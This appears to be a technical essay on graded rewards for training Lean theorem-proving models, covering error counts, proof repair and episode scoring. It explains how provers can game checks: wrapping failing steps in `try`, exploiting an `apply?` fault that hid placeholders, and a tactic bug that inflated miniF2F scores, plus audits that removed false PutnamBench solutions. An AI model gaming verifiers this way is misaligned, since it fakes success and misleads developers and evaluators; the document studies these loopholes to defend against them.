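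The strict combinators can also affect the error count. Since version 4.20.0, when `all_goals` fails during error recovery, Lean fills in the goals where the tactic failed and keeps the messages, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0* (2025). If `assumption` fails on three goals, `all_goals assumption` can therefore report three errors, while `any_goals assumption` reports one.

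People have good reasons to use all of these. Someone who splits a proof into ten similar cases can add `<;> try assumption` to finish the easy ones, then handle the rest by hand. `first | linarith | nlinarith` tries a faster tactic before a slower one.

A prover that writes a whole proof at once has another reason to use the `<;>` combinator, because it can't see which goals are left at each point. If the proof is already finished, an extra tactic on a new line causes an error because there are no goals, but Lean skips the same tactic if it is attached with `<;>`.

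Provers can repeatedly write tactics that do nothing. Kim and Yun print a failed attempt at a 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, written by the prover they started from before they trained it with their tactic scores. The last line is an `exact` followed by nine copies of `<;> assumption`, none of which can run because `exact` leaves no new goals. Provers can therefore produce such tactics without a graded reward.

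### Tactics that succeed and leave the goal open

Some tactics count as successful without finishing the goal. The simplifier, `simp`, normally fails only if it can't change anything, so it succeeds even when it rewrites the goal into a form that is harder to prove. When `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, can't prove the goal, it tries to rearrange the expression instead. If that changes anything, Lean prints a suggestion and no error.

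The *Lean 4 tactic index* includes a version of the automatic tactic `aesop` that doesn't fail when it can't solve the goal. According to its description, it should be used only for exploration, and using `aesop` in the middle of a proof is even worse than using `simp` there. People usually object to `simp` there because the form of the goal it leaves can change when the library changes, which breaks the lines that follow.

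If neither `simp` nor `nlinarith` makes useful progress, an error count therefore deducts a point for `nlinarith`, because it either closes the goal or fails, but may deduct nothing for `simp`.

### Hiding three errors with `try`

The earlier `rotate` theorem, which derives `q ∧ r ∧ p` from `p ∧ q ∧ r`, shows how much `try` can change a score. After `refine` splits the goal into three, `assumption` fails in each of the three bullets, so Lean reports three errors. Suppose the model puts `try` in front of each bullet.

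```
theorem rotate (p q r : Prop) (h : p ∧ q ∧ r) : q ∧ r ∧ p := by
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  try · assumption
  try · assumption
  try · assumption
```

Each `assumption` still fails, but `try` suppresses the failure. At the end, Lean reports one `unsolved goals` error that lists q, r and p, and the model has proved nothing new.

The position of `try` matters because a bullet has to close its goal. If the model writes `· try assumption` instead, Lean reports unsolved goals in each bullet, and the count stays at three.

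The next table compares both edits with the original and with a real improvement, in which the model proves the first goal using `exact h.2.1` and leaves the other two bullets unchanged. As before, a failed tactic has a weight of 1 and an `unsolved goals` error has a weight of 0.5. The last column adds up Kim and Yun's scores for a failed proof, counting each line as one tactic.

| Version | Errors | Raw count | Weighted by type | Stage | Kim and Yun's scores, total |
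|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 failed tactics | −3 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| `try` inside each bullet | 3 unsolved goals | −3 | −1.5 | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| `try` before each bullet | 1 unsolved goals | −1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| First goal proved | 2 failed tactics | −2 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.30 |

The version with `try` before each bullet scores best under every rule (tied in one case), ahead of the only version that proves anything new. If these four attempts formed a GRPO group with the raw count as the reward, the `try` version would get an advantage of +1.51, and the version that proves something new would get +0.30.

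The weighted score changes even more when the hidden errors are serious. A proof with three bullets that each cite a nonexistent theorem would lose 6 points, but only 0.5 with `try` before each bullet.

Kim and Yun's scores improve because no tactic contains the remaining error. Lean reports unsolved goals at the word `by`, so all four lines count as clean. (A cruder rule that looked only at the reported position would make the opposite mistake and place the error before the first tactic.)

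When a later tactic depends on the failed one, hiding the failure moves the first error to the later tactic. Suppose the third of five tactics fails, and the model wraps it in `try`. If the fourth tactic needs a fact the third should have supplied, the fourth now fails. The first-error rule counts three clean tactics instead of two, so a reward for the share of tactics before the first error rises from 40% to 60%.

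A model could go further and wrap every line in `try`. For any theorem, the only error left would then be `unsolved goals`, apart from a parse error or a timeout. This gives the same raw error count as the one-line stub from earlier, but the text still looks like a serious attempt. It would meet any minimum length, and it contains no `sorry`.

These conclusions follow from the scoring rules and from how Lean handles errors. No published training run seems to show a prover learning to wrap failing steps in `try`. But the edit is very small and provers already use combinators often, so a prover trained on an error-count reward would probably learn it before it learned to make careful deletions.

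*Potential tactic bug* (Gittis, 2025) reports a different kind of tactic problem, which a prover found during training. The prover's score on miniF2F rose to 99.83%, and all the proofs used the same bug. In the example, the proof abandons the problem, sets out to prove that 2 is less than 2, and ends with two automatic tactics, after which Lean's editor display showed no goals left. Using `try` would be easier to learn, because it works as documented and the model wouldn't need to find a bug.

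### How `apply?` hid a placeholder

The best-documented case of an unreported failure in a published prover involves `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for theorems that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions. People use it while writing a proof, then replace it with one of them. If `apply?` can't finish the goal, it fills the gap with a placeholder, and Lean should warn that the theorem uses `sorry`.

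Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, found that this warning could disappear in Lean 4.9.0. Zhu reduced the problem to a two-line "proof" of `False`, a statement that has no proof. The fault worked as follows:

1. The first line introduced a type whose universe level (a label that Lean uses to keep track of the sizes of types) didn't appear in the theorem's statement. This is an error, but Lean checks for it only after the tactics have run.
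2. `apply?` failed to prove the goal and filled it with the kind of placeholder that Lean uses after an error. Any tactic that creates one is supposed to log an error first, because Lean suppresses later errors that involve it. `apply?` logged nothing.
3. Lean then found the universe error. The message contained the placeholder, so Lean suppressed it.
4. The suppressed error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem further. Lean never reached the step that adds the theorem to its environment and warns about `sorry`.

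The resulting file contained no theorem, but Zhu found that the editor showed no errors or warnings and that a build set to fail on any warning succeeded. Even `lean4checker`, a tool that rechecks compiled proofs, reported success, probably because there was no theorem to recheck.

Kim Morrison, replying to Zhu, classed this as a fault in Lean's user interface. The logic was still sound, because the kernel had never accepted the proof and later proofs couldn't use the theorem. But a training program that equates "no errors" with "proved" would still count the theorem as proved.

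Zhu started from three incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, also count at least three affected proofs, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam university competition. They print the two PutnamBench proofs, both by the 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

One of these is a 2005 problem about an n-by-n grid filled with 1s and −1s under certain conditions. The prover has to show that if the grid contains an a-by-b block of 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model restated this inequality in terms of cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones, and then called `apply?` on the result. None of the other steps proves any substantial part of the inequality. Restating it in cardinals caused the universe error that hid the placeholder, though the restatement has no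 apparent use in the proof.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* describes training with a binary reward, so this fault isn't evidence against graded rewards in particular. It's also unclear whether training taught the model the trick. Zhu suspects the model came across it by generating a huge number of proofs. If the training program accepted such proofs, reinforcement learning would have made them more common.

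A graded reward would give a model another reason to use `apply?`, even without the fault. In a proof that fails elsewhere, the model could replace a failing block with `apply?`, which would remove the block's error without producing a warning. This works like inserting `sorry`, except that a text search for "sorry" won't find it.

### What an audit of PutnamBench found

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* shows how much these proofs can distort a result. The researchers tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 659 PutnamBench problems, using both plain sampling and a tree search. In plain sampling, the model writes many independent proofs. The tree search tries different proof plans and spends more attempts on those that have done well so far.

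They then added `#print axioms` to every proof that had compiled, ran Lean again, and rejected any that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

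Before the audit, raising the number of attempts in plain sampling from 32 to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but the audit reduced that gain to one.

The tree search produced more than twice as many false solutions as plain sampling. A plausible reason is that the search gives a plan a higher reward when more of the resulting proofs compile, so a plan that leads to the exploit would get more attempts. But the researchers say they don't attribute the difference to the search. They suggest only that searching could increase how often the model uses an exploit it has already learned.

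This caution seems right. The search also found more real solutions, and with 128 attempts the audit removed similar shares from both methods, 44% for plain sampling and 43% for tree search. With 32 attempts, the shares were 31% and 41%, but the 31% figure rests on only four proofs. Each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run.

The audit also covered Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B on all four test sets, and none of their successful proofs depended on `sorryAx`. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B sometimes wrote similar `apply?` patterns on the other test sets, but none of these produced a false success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The audit supports the weaker claim that some provers exploit some loopholes on some problems.

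### Why the sources name different Lean versions

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* used Lean 4.9.0 for its tests. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the fault affected versions before 4.20.0, and the audit found placeholders on Lean 4.15.0. But according to the discussion Zhu started, the original example has produced a message since version 4.13.0. These accounts are more compatible than they seem.

From version 4.13.0, Lean checked universe levels at a later stage, so it could continue past the error, add the theorem and give the usual warning about `sorry`. Zhu then found a related example, using a definition instead of a theorem, that still produced no message. The developers fixed this in a test release of version 4.20.0.

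The audited proofs on Lean 4.15.0 must have contained placeholders that the evaluation's first check missed. If Lean behaved as it did with Zhu's example, it warned about them. The first check probably missed them because it searched the proof's text for the word `sorry`, which a proof using `apply?` doesn't contain. The paper describes the check as a scan for that word, but it also says that the checking server can detect placeholders, so this explanation isn't certain.

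The same `apply?` proof can fail an audit for different reasons on different versions of Lean. When Morrison tested a tool for grading student proofs with Lean 4.15.0, the tool reported that the proof contained `sorry`. With Lean 4.9.0, it reported that the theorem didn't exist. A program that rejects a proof only when `sorryAx` appears in the output of `#print axioms` would accept this one on Lean 4.9.0.

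Older versions of Lean are still used for training. Kim and Yun used Lean 4.9.0-rc1, a test release of the version in which Zhu found the fault, so it probably had the same fault. They don't report any proofs that exploited it.

### Can a training program detect empty steps?

Lean can record the goals before and after each tactic, so a training program can check whether a step changed anything. In the `rotate` example, the three `try` lines leave the goals unchanged, so the program could withhold credit for them. This would help most with rewards for individual tactics, like Kim and Yun's.

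It wouldn't fix the error count, because the proof would still have one error after the program removed the three lines. The program could instead count the open goals in the message, which would make the score −3 again. But if the model then deleted `refine`, the original theorem would be the only open goal, and the score would improve to −1. Ji and colleagues' reward for reducing the number of goals has a related problem, since it gives no credit for a useful split.

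Comparing goals also misses steps that change the proof state without helping, such as a useless `simp` or the pointless `have` steps mentioned earlier. The model could also swap the two sides of an equation and then swap them back, changing the goal each time. Comparing each state with all the earlier ones would catch the second swap, but not the `simp` or the `have`.

Linters for Lean automate some of these checks. One in Mathlib flags tactics that leave the goals unchanged, and another flags tactics that never run, like the nine copies of `<;> assumption`. Both are useful for cleaning up finished proofs, but they normally skip a theorem that contains an error because their results would be unreliable. A graded reward needs this information for failed proofs, so a developer would have to write a version that works on them.

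### What checking the axioms can and can't do

Axiom checks suit finished proofs best. Most proofs that use Mathlib depend on at most three standard axioms, so a training program can reject a proof that uses any others. It should also reject a proof if the theorem is missing. This second check would have caught the `apply?` fault on Lean 4.9.0.

In failed proofs, an axiom check doesn't distinguish the model's placeholders from Lean's own. It also doesn't detect failures inside `try`, because they don't create placeholders.

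Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend checking axioms, using versions of Lean with known faults fixed, and making the verification in training rewards as strict as possible. They describe comparator, a tool released by the Lean community that accepts only a conservative set of axioms. It rules out tactics like `native_decide`, which proves a statement by running compiled code and so requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. They warn that comparator doesn't solve every problem, citing the `apply?` fault as an example.

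Even a proof with acceptable axioms can be wrong if the kernel has a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, but exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Checking proofs with a second, independently written kernel gives some protection against bugs the two kernels don't share.

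### Would it help to ban combinators?

A ban on `try` alone would achieve very little. The tactic `skip` does nothing and always succeeds, so `first | t | skip` behaves exactly like `try t`. A model could also write `repeat t`, which hides the failure of `t`. An effective ban would have to cover most of the combinators in the first table.

A ban would also remove useful proofs. Kim and Yun show their trained model's proof of a ProofNet identity about complex numbers. After two lines that rewrite and simplify the goal, the proof ends with `ring_nf`, then `<;> simp` with some hints, then `<;> ring_nf`. The later tactics run only if the earlier ones leave goals unsolved. Under a ban, the prover would have to predict which tactic finishes the goal, and an otherwise correct proof could fail because of one extra line.

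A narrower rule would allow combinators everywhere but remove their advantage in failed proofs. Any proof that Lean accepts would get the full reward, whatever tactics it uses. In a rejected proof, steps inside `try`, `first` or `repeat` would earn no partial credit, and each failure they hid would count as an error. Lean would have to record these failures, because they don't appear in the usual list of messages.

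This would sometimes penalize a sensible use of `try` in a failed proof. For example, in a proof with ten cases, `<;> try assumption` might finish six and leave four for later lines, and the rule would count those four as errors. To avoid this, the program could count a hidden failure only if the goal was still open at the end of the proof. In the `rotate` example, q, r and p all remain open, so the three hidden failures would count in addition to the `unsolved goals` error. The version with `try` before each bullet would then score −4, compared with −3 for the original.

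## When does removing an error bring a proof closer to completion?

Deleting a failing step or wrapping it in `try` removes the error without repairing the proof. Real repairs also remove errors, so a developer who wants to reward a model for correcting its proofs needs a way to distinguish the two.

### Three kinds of edit

This constructed theorem says that if a is at most b, then a × a is at most b × b.

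```
theorem square_le (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a * a ≤ b * b := by
  have h1 : a * a ≤ a * b := by
    exact Nat.le_mul_le (Nat.le_refl a) h
  have h2 : a * b ≤ b * b := by
    intro h
    omega
  exact Nat.le_trans h1 h2
```

The plan is sound because both intermediate claims are true and the last line correctly derives the theorem from them. But Lean reports two errors. There is no theorem called `Nat.le_mul_le`, and `intro h` fails because the goal isn't an implication and so has no assumption to name. That failure ends the block, so `omega` never runs.

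Some small fixes complete a proof. Correcting the name to `Nat.mul_le_mul` proves the first claim. If the name had been the only mistake, Lean would now accept the whole theorem.

Other edits let Lean reach the mathematical difficulty. If the model deletes `intro h`, `omega` runs and fails because it can't reason about a product of two variables, so the block still has one error.

A shallow repair only removes the error message. The model could weaken the claims to `a * a ≤ a * a` and `a * b ≤ a * b`, which are trivial to prove. The last line then fails because it no longer has the facts it needs. The model could also move the gap by replacing both claims with a single claim that restates the theorem, trying `omega` on it, and ending with `exact` and that claim's name.

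| Version | Errors | Original claims proved | Does the last line work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Lemma name corrected | 1 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| `intro h` deleted | 2 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Both claims weakened | 1 | 0 of 2 | No |
| Both claims replaced with the theorem itself | 1 | 0 of 2 | Yes |

Ranking the edits by error count puts the corrected name level with both shallow repairs, and the edit that exposed the real difficulty last. An error can disappear because Lean now accepts the original claim or because the claim has changed, and the count is the same in both cases.

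The text of the error messages doesn't show whether a proof is closer to completion either. *Compile to Compress* (2026), which trains provers to refine failed proofs, treats Lean's messages as a lossy summary of what went wrong. Very different proofs can produce the same message, and the paper argues that these proofs often need similar corrections. That makes the messages useful for choosing an edit, but a poor guide to how much work is left afterwards.

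Developers of repair systems already try to discourage shallow repairs. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark for verifying software in Lean, uses a repair prompt that lets the model change the statement of a broken lemma but not the main theorem, and tells it to solve errors instead of avoiding them. Banning all changes to lemmas would go too far, because some lemmas are false or lack an assumption they need, and weakening them can be the right repair. *BlueprintRepair* tests models on 142 deliberately broken proof outlines, of which 23 contain a claim that is false or too strong and another 34 contain a claim that lacks a needed assumption.

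*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prompts the model to start with early syntax or scope errors, since these could cause later ones. This is sensible, but a model that follows the advice will often make the second kind of edit, which can leave the error count unchanged or raise it.

Good provers may make most small fixes on their own. In *Magenta* (2026), which tests systems on 30 competition problems, the prover Leanstral checks its work with Lean before submitting it. Of the distinct results it got back from these checks, 54.73% contained an error or a tool failure, ranging from syntax errors to misused library functions. The failures in the proofs it submitted were mostly unproved obligations and violations of the rules for a valid submission. The developer of such a prover would learn little from an error count about the obligations that remain.

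### How often does a model find the fix?

Wang and colleagues' repair experiment mostly tests the first kind of edit, because they made each broken proof by damaging a correct one. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned earlier and two existing 8-billion-parameter provers. They gave every model one try at each of 1,835 broken proofs.

| How they damaged the proof | Qwen 4B, before | Qwen 4B, after | Goedel 8B, before | Goedel 8B, after |
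|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped tactics | 1.8% | 39.7% | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| Swapped one theorem | 0.5% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Language model wrote one line | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Language model rewrote the end | 0.0% | 13.2% | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| All | 1.1% | 27.4% | 15.5% | 34.6% |

Qwen could barely repair anything at first, and it improved on every kind of damage. Goedel was already a prover, and its gains came from the swaps; it hardly changed on mistakes written by a language model. Kimina, the other prover, shows nearly the same pattern. The language model's mistakes are the most like a prover's own, so the overall gain probably overstates how much the training would help with real failed proofs. A 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel, which Wang and colleagues didn't train further, did better on these mistakes than any model they trained, at 28.5% for single lines and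 32.6% for rewritten endings.

Wang and colleagues had also trained these models to explain each error. Without the explanations, the repair rate rose to 31.2% for Qwen, 36.7% for Goedel and 36.9% for Kimina. A repair counted as successful if the output compiled. That test alone would also accept an output that replaced the theorem with an easier one.

### Repairing one tactic at a time

In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) added the Qwen repair model trained without explanations to a proof search. At each step, a smaller model proposes K tactics and Lean tries them. When Lean rejects one, the repair model gets the goal, the tactic and Lean's message, and proposes a replacement. The search allows up to R repairs per tactic, so R = 0 is ordinary sampling. Each theorem has a limit of 600 seconds.

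They ran every combination of four values of K and four of R on 1,990 theorems from the LeanDojo benchmark.

| Tactics sampled per step (K) | Solved, no repair | Solved, one repair | Solved, up to three repairs | Average time, no repair | Average time, one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 9.0% | 9.4% | 29.7 s | 30.3 s |
| 3 | 20.9% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 54.9 s | 83.9 s |
| 5 | 29.9% | 33.5% | 34.0% | 116.0 s | 191.6 s |
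| 8 | 34.8% | 38.7% | 38.8% | 200.5 s | 367.3 s |

With up to three repairs, the search proved 45 to 82 more theorems, a gain of 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points. The first repair accounted for 84 to 96% of the gain. With eight tactics per step, the second repair added two theorems and the third added one.

The gain was larger on Lean Workbook, a set of competition-style problems, where the search had no help finding relevant library theorems. The search solved 17 of 89 test problems without repair, 27 with one repair and 28 with two. Each time, it still solved every problem it had solved with fewer repairs.

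The logs also show that removing an error rarely mattered. With K = 8 and one repair, Lean rejected 89,634 sampled tactics, and the repair model turned 5,543 of them (6.2%) into ones it accepted. Yet the search solved only 83 new theorems, and it lost six because repairs used up the time. That is about 67 successful repairs for every new theorem. Many of the repairs were probably in theorems that the search proved anyway, so 1 in 67 isn't the chance that a given repair helps. But even if each new proof used several repairs, a reward for every removed error would have rewarded all 5,543, most of which made no difference to which theorems the search proved.

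The kind of error made a big difference to whether the repair worked.

| Error | Rejected tactics | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No progress, including failed `simp` | 10,110 | 14.6% |
| `apply` or `exact` failed | 1,600 | 13.2% |
| `rfl` failed | 8,847 | 11.0% |
| Unknown identifier | 7,164 | 5.4% |
| Rewrite failed | 16,141 | 4.7% |
| Missing type information | 4,712 | 2.0% |
| Syntax | 3,731 | 2.0% |
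| Type mismatch | 17,839 | 1.8% |
| Unsolved goals or timeout | 2,391 | 0.8% |
| Other | 17,099 | 7.1% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that almost all the benefit comes from shallow failures in running a tactic, where a small edit is enough, and that a type mismatch usually calls for a different strategy. The repair rates support the general idea, but the first three rows of the table make up only 48% of the successful repairs. The table also includes any repaired tactic that Lean accepted, even if it never appeared in a finished proof, so a replacement `simp` that rewrites the goal into something useless would count as a success. The errors that are easiest to repair may therefore not be the ones whose repair leads to a proof.

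Repairs also take time that could have gone to new samples, so Deng and colleagues gave the searches with and without repair the same time limit for each theorem. At K = 8, the search with one repair led by 0.6 points with a limit of 100 seconds and by 2.8 points with 600 seconds. At K = 1, it led by about two points throughout. Repair fell behind only at limits of around 50 seconds. Because their timings were noisy, they treat these results only as a trend.

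This comparison still favors repair because both searches use the same K, and a search without repair could use the time saved to sample more tactics at each step. Sampling eight tactics without repair solved 34.8% of the theorems in an average of 200.5 seconds, while sampling five with one repair solved 33.5% in 191.6 seconds. Deng and colleagues caution that timeouts distort these averages, but the two results give no sign that repair was the better use of the time. They didn't try more than eight tactics per step, so there is no run without repair that took about as long as their best run with it.

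### Is reading the error better than trying again?

A second attempt might succeed because the model read the error, or just because it was a second attempt. To separate these explanations, Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, use the same failed proof for each problem and change what the prompt says about it. They tested a general model, Qwen3.6-27B, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on difficult miniF2F problems, without further training. Each model had four tries per prompt, and a problem counted as solved if at least one succeeded.

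Every prompt in the table contains the theorem and an instruction to write a correct, complete proof. All but the first also include a statement that an earlier attempt failed. A "wrong error" comes from another problem but has the same broad type and a similar length.

| What else the prompt contains | Qwen (167 problems) | DeepSeek (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure only | 33 | 35 |
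| Correct error | 41 | 30 |
| Wrong error | 47 | 32 |
| The model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and correct error | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof and wrong error | 27 | 12 |
| Failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

When Qwen's prompt includes the failed proof, adding the correct error message raises the number of solved problems from 18 to 40. A wrong error message raises it only to 27, so the content of the message matters. But 40 is no better than the 45 that Qwen solved with no information about the failure, so the correct message roughly makes up for the harm done by showing the failed proof. DeepSeek got no such benefit from the error message and did far better starting fresh.

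The harm seems to come from showing the model its own failed proof, since another theorem's failed proof did little damage. With its own failed proof in the prompt, DeepSeek copied it exactly in 60.8% of tries and Qwen in 16.6%. When the prompt contained another theorem's failed proof instead, they reproduced their own failed proofs in less than 2% of tries. Li and Li don't claim that copying causes the lower success rate, but an exact copy of a failed proof will fail again.

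Most of Qwen's benefit came from small fixes. In 50 of the 167 problems, the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version, and Lean's message usually pointed to the obsolete keyword `begin`. Showing Qwen the correct error raised the number of these problems solved from 8 to 25. In the other 117, the number rose from 10 to 15, which could be noise. By contrast, in 18 of DeepSeek's failed proofs, the message named an unknown theorem that had existed in the 2024 version of Mathlib. Lean could report that the old name was unknown, but DeepSeek may never have learned the new one.

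Li and Li also ran longer series of up to 64 attempts, in which each prompt included recent failures. They used 11 problems per model and ten runs per problem.

| What the prompt keeps from earlier attempts | Qwen, solved within 64 attempts | DeepSeek, solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and their errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
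| Errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |

As before, the errors helped Qwen make better use of its failed proofs, but this didn't beat starting fresh. With only 11 problems, Qwen's deficit of 18.3 points is uncertain (95% interval −41.8 to +5.3), unlike DeepSeek's deficit of 50.7 points.

Comparing the methods by number of attempts also favours repair, because repair prompts contain old proofs and are much longer. Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. With a total budget of 200,000 tokens per method, repair was 25.9 points behind fresh attempts for Qwen and 73.5 points behind for DeepSeek. Even when we count only the tokens the model writes, the measure most favourable to repair, the two methods were level for Qwen at 20,000 tokens and repair was still well behind for DeepSeek.

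These results come from models with no special training for repair and prompts that contained raw failed proofs, so they don't show that repair is useless in general. Li and Li point out that *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) found revision more efficient than repeated single attempts, with stronger models, a library search and a managed record of earlier work. The Purdue search also gives the repair model one failed tactic at a time, which leaves much less to copy. But a developer can't assume that the error message is why a model succeeds on its second turn. A fair test would compare repair with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

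### Choosing between two failed proofs

Liu, Yu and He's August 2026 search system relies on the judge described earlier, a language model that picks the more promising of two failed proofs. The system uses it to choose a first draft, accept or reject each revision, and choose a new draft when the search stops making progress.

The judge helps a little. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a random choice, the share of theorems solved fell from 59.28% to 57.16%, and the cost rose slightly. They didn't compare the judge with choosing the draft with fewer errors, so there is no evidence that the judge does better.

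Even in runs that ended in a proof, the judge rejected 50.4% of the revisions. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that revisions often make a proof worse. That may be true, but they didn't test whether the rejected drafts would have led to a proof, so the conclusion depends on the judge being right. The judge was GPT-5-mini, which also wrote many of the drafts, and it preferred its own draft to DeepSeek's in 58.6% of 391 comparisons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may not track real progress and suggest using an independent one.

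A better test could use their repeated repair runs from the same failed drafts, described earlier. It would rank the drafts once by the judge's assessment and once by error count, then compare how well each ranking predicts which drafts ended in a proof.

### What would count as progress?

The most direct test of a repair is whether it makes the proof easier to finish. Suppose a repair model tries to complete a draft N times and succeeds in a fraction V of those attempts. The value of an edit is V after the edit minus V before it. This test could identify all three kinds of edit without anyone classifying them.

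Estimating the difference in V between two drafts takes many runs. When V is near one half, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/N), where N is the number of runs per draft, or 0.32 for five runs. Reliably detecting an improvement of 20 percentage points takes about 100 runs per draft. With up to 32 rounds per run, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, scoring one edit could take 6,400 rounds across the two drafts.

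The result also depends on the model doing the repairs. DeepSeek solved 12 problems when it had its failed proof and the error, and 34 when it started fresh. Deleting the whole proof could therefore raise V for DeepSeek, and the deletion really would help. V measures how useful a draft is to a particular model rather than how much of the proof is in place. To learn whether the draft contributed anything, a developer should also measure V for an empty proof.

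Counting the goals that a repair closes takes much less work. *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MathEye, a system that could help with masking. It replaces each failing part of a proof with `sorry`, so that Lean can check the rest, and then lists the goals that remain. In the paper's example, a theorem about odd functions, two steps of one lemma fail. One is to show that f(0) = 0, which is immediate for an odd function. The other uses the fundamental theorem of calculus and needs several library facts about continuity and integrals.

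A plain count treats these two goals as equal, although MathEye gives them costs of 1 and 2. The goals are also linked to other claims in the proof. MathEye asks a mathematician to confirm the claims it can't prove, and confirming the lemma itself costs 2 and makes both goals unnecessary. Across 30 problems, analysing these dependencies cut the number of questions by 55%. Chen and colleagues use the costs to save a mathematician's time, but a reward that counts open goals has the same problem, because two goals may take less work than one. The model can also turn two goals into one by restating the theorem, as in the `square_le` example.

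Checking that the original theorem is unchanged is necessary and takes little work. The safest way is to give the model no chance to change it. Li and Li's checker takes only the body of each proof and inserts it under the original statement. Other systems rely on instructions, such as the one in *h1*'s prompt to restore the statement if the working file no longer matches the original. The Minimal Agent uses a language model to check that the statement is the same, and that model can make mistakes. When models in the *BlueprintRepair* experiment rewrote a whole file, 12 of the responses no longer contained the target theorem, and the system rejected all of them.

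Even with the theorem fixed, a model can make shallow repairs to the claims inside the proof. To avoid rewarding these, a developer could give credit only when Lean accepts a claim from the previous draft with its statement unchanged and the theorem still follows from the claims. In the `square_le` example, this rule rewards correcting the lemma name but not the two shallow repairs. Replacing a false claim with a true one gets no credit until the model proves the new claim in a later draft. Deleting `intro h` also gets no credit, because it proves no claim. The deletion helps only if the model then reads the new error and replaces `omega` with a tactic that works.

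## How should reward be shared across a series of repair attempts?

A model that corrects its own proofs writes several drafts of each one, and the developer has to decide which drafts count towards the reward. A full attempt at a theorem is called an episode, and each draft together with Lean's output is a turn. If a proof fails twice and passes on the third turn, the reward could depend on the last draft alone, on all three, or on how much each revision helped. This choice affects both the model's first draft and its later repairs.

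### Four ways to score an episode

Suppose each draft loses one point per error, and an episode consists of three failed drafts with five, two and four errors. The main options give this episode very different rewards:

- Final draft only: −4
- Best draft: −2
- Every draft's score added up: −5 − 2 − 4 = −11
- Every improvement added up: +3 for the first revision and −2 for the second, or +1

With a binary reward, scoring the final draft and scoring the best draft give the same result as long as the episode stops when Lean accepts a proof. With a graded reward, scoring the final draft discourages risky edits near the end, while scoring the best draft lets the model experiment freely because a worse revision doesn't lower the reward.

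The best-draft rule works badly if the score sometimes overrates a draft. If 5% of drafts are overrated, an episode with 20 drafts has a 64% chance of containing at least one. The model then keeps the credit even if it later removes whatever caused the overrating.

Adding up every draft's score makes the total depend on the number of turns. If failed drafts have negative scores, each extra one lowers the total, so the model may do better by giving up early. If they have positive scores, the model can gain by continuing without making progress.

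Ma and colleagues avoid giving credit for each turn because, they write, it makes an unproductive extra turn slightly worthwhile and the model learns to pad its episodes. They give no figures for this, but the incentive could be large on their scoring scale. If scores were added up, a poor program scoring 0.2 on every turn would earn 4 points over 20 turns, more than the maximum of 3 for a program that verified immediately.

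They therefore score only each episode's best submission. They also deduct 0.25 for each resubmission of an unchanged program and for each turn without a valid action, up to a limit. The first deduction applies only to exact copies, so a model could avoid it by adding a space, but the best-submission rule gives it little reason to resubmit a failed program. In three of their four main runs, the number of submissions per episode fell during training.

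A drawback of a single reward per episode is that every token gets the same advantage, so if the third draft succeeds, training also reinforces the two failed drafts. Standard GRPO has the same problem within a single proof, where sound and faulty tactics get the same advantage, but an episode of repair attempts is a much longer text.

### Why rewarding improvement can backfire

Rewarding each fall in the error count looks like a natural way to give credit to the right turn. If the drafts have E₁, E₂, …, E_T errors, the total is

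(E₁ − E₂) + (E₂ − E₃) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₁ − E_T

If each attempt is rewarded for the drop in error count, the intermediate counts cancel and the total reward is the first count minus the last. The model therefore earns more by writing a worse first draft. An episode that starts with 12 errors and ends with 2 earns 10 points, although the proof still fails, while one that starts with 5 errors and ends with an accepted proof earns only 5.

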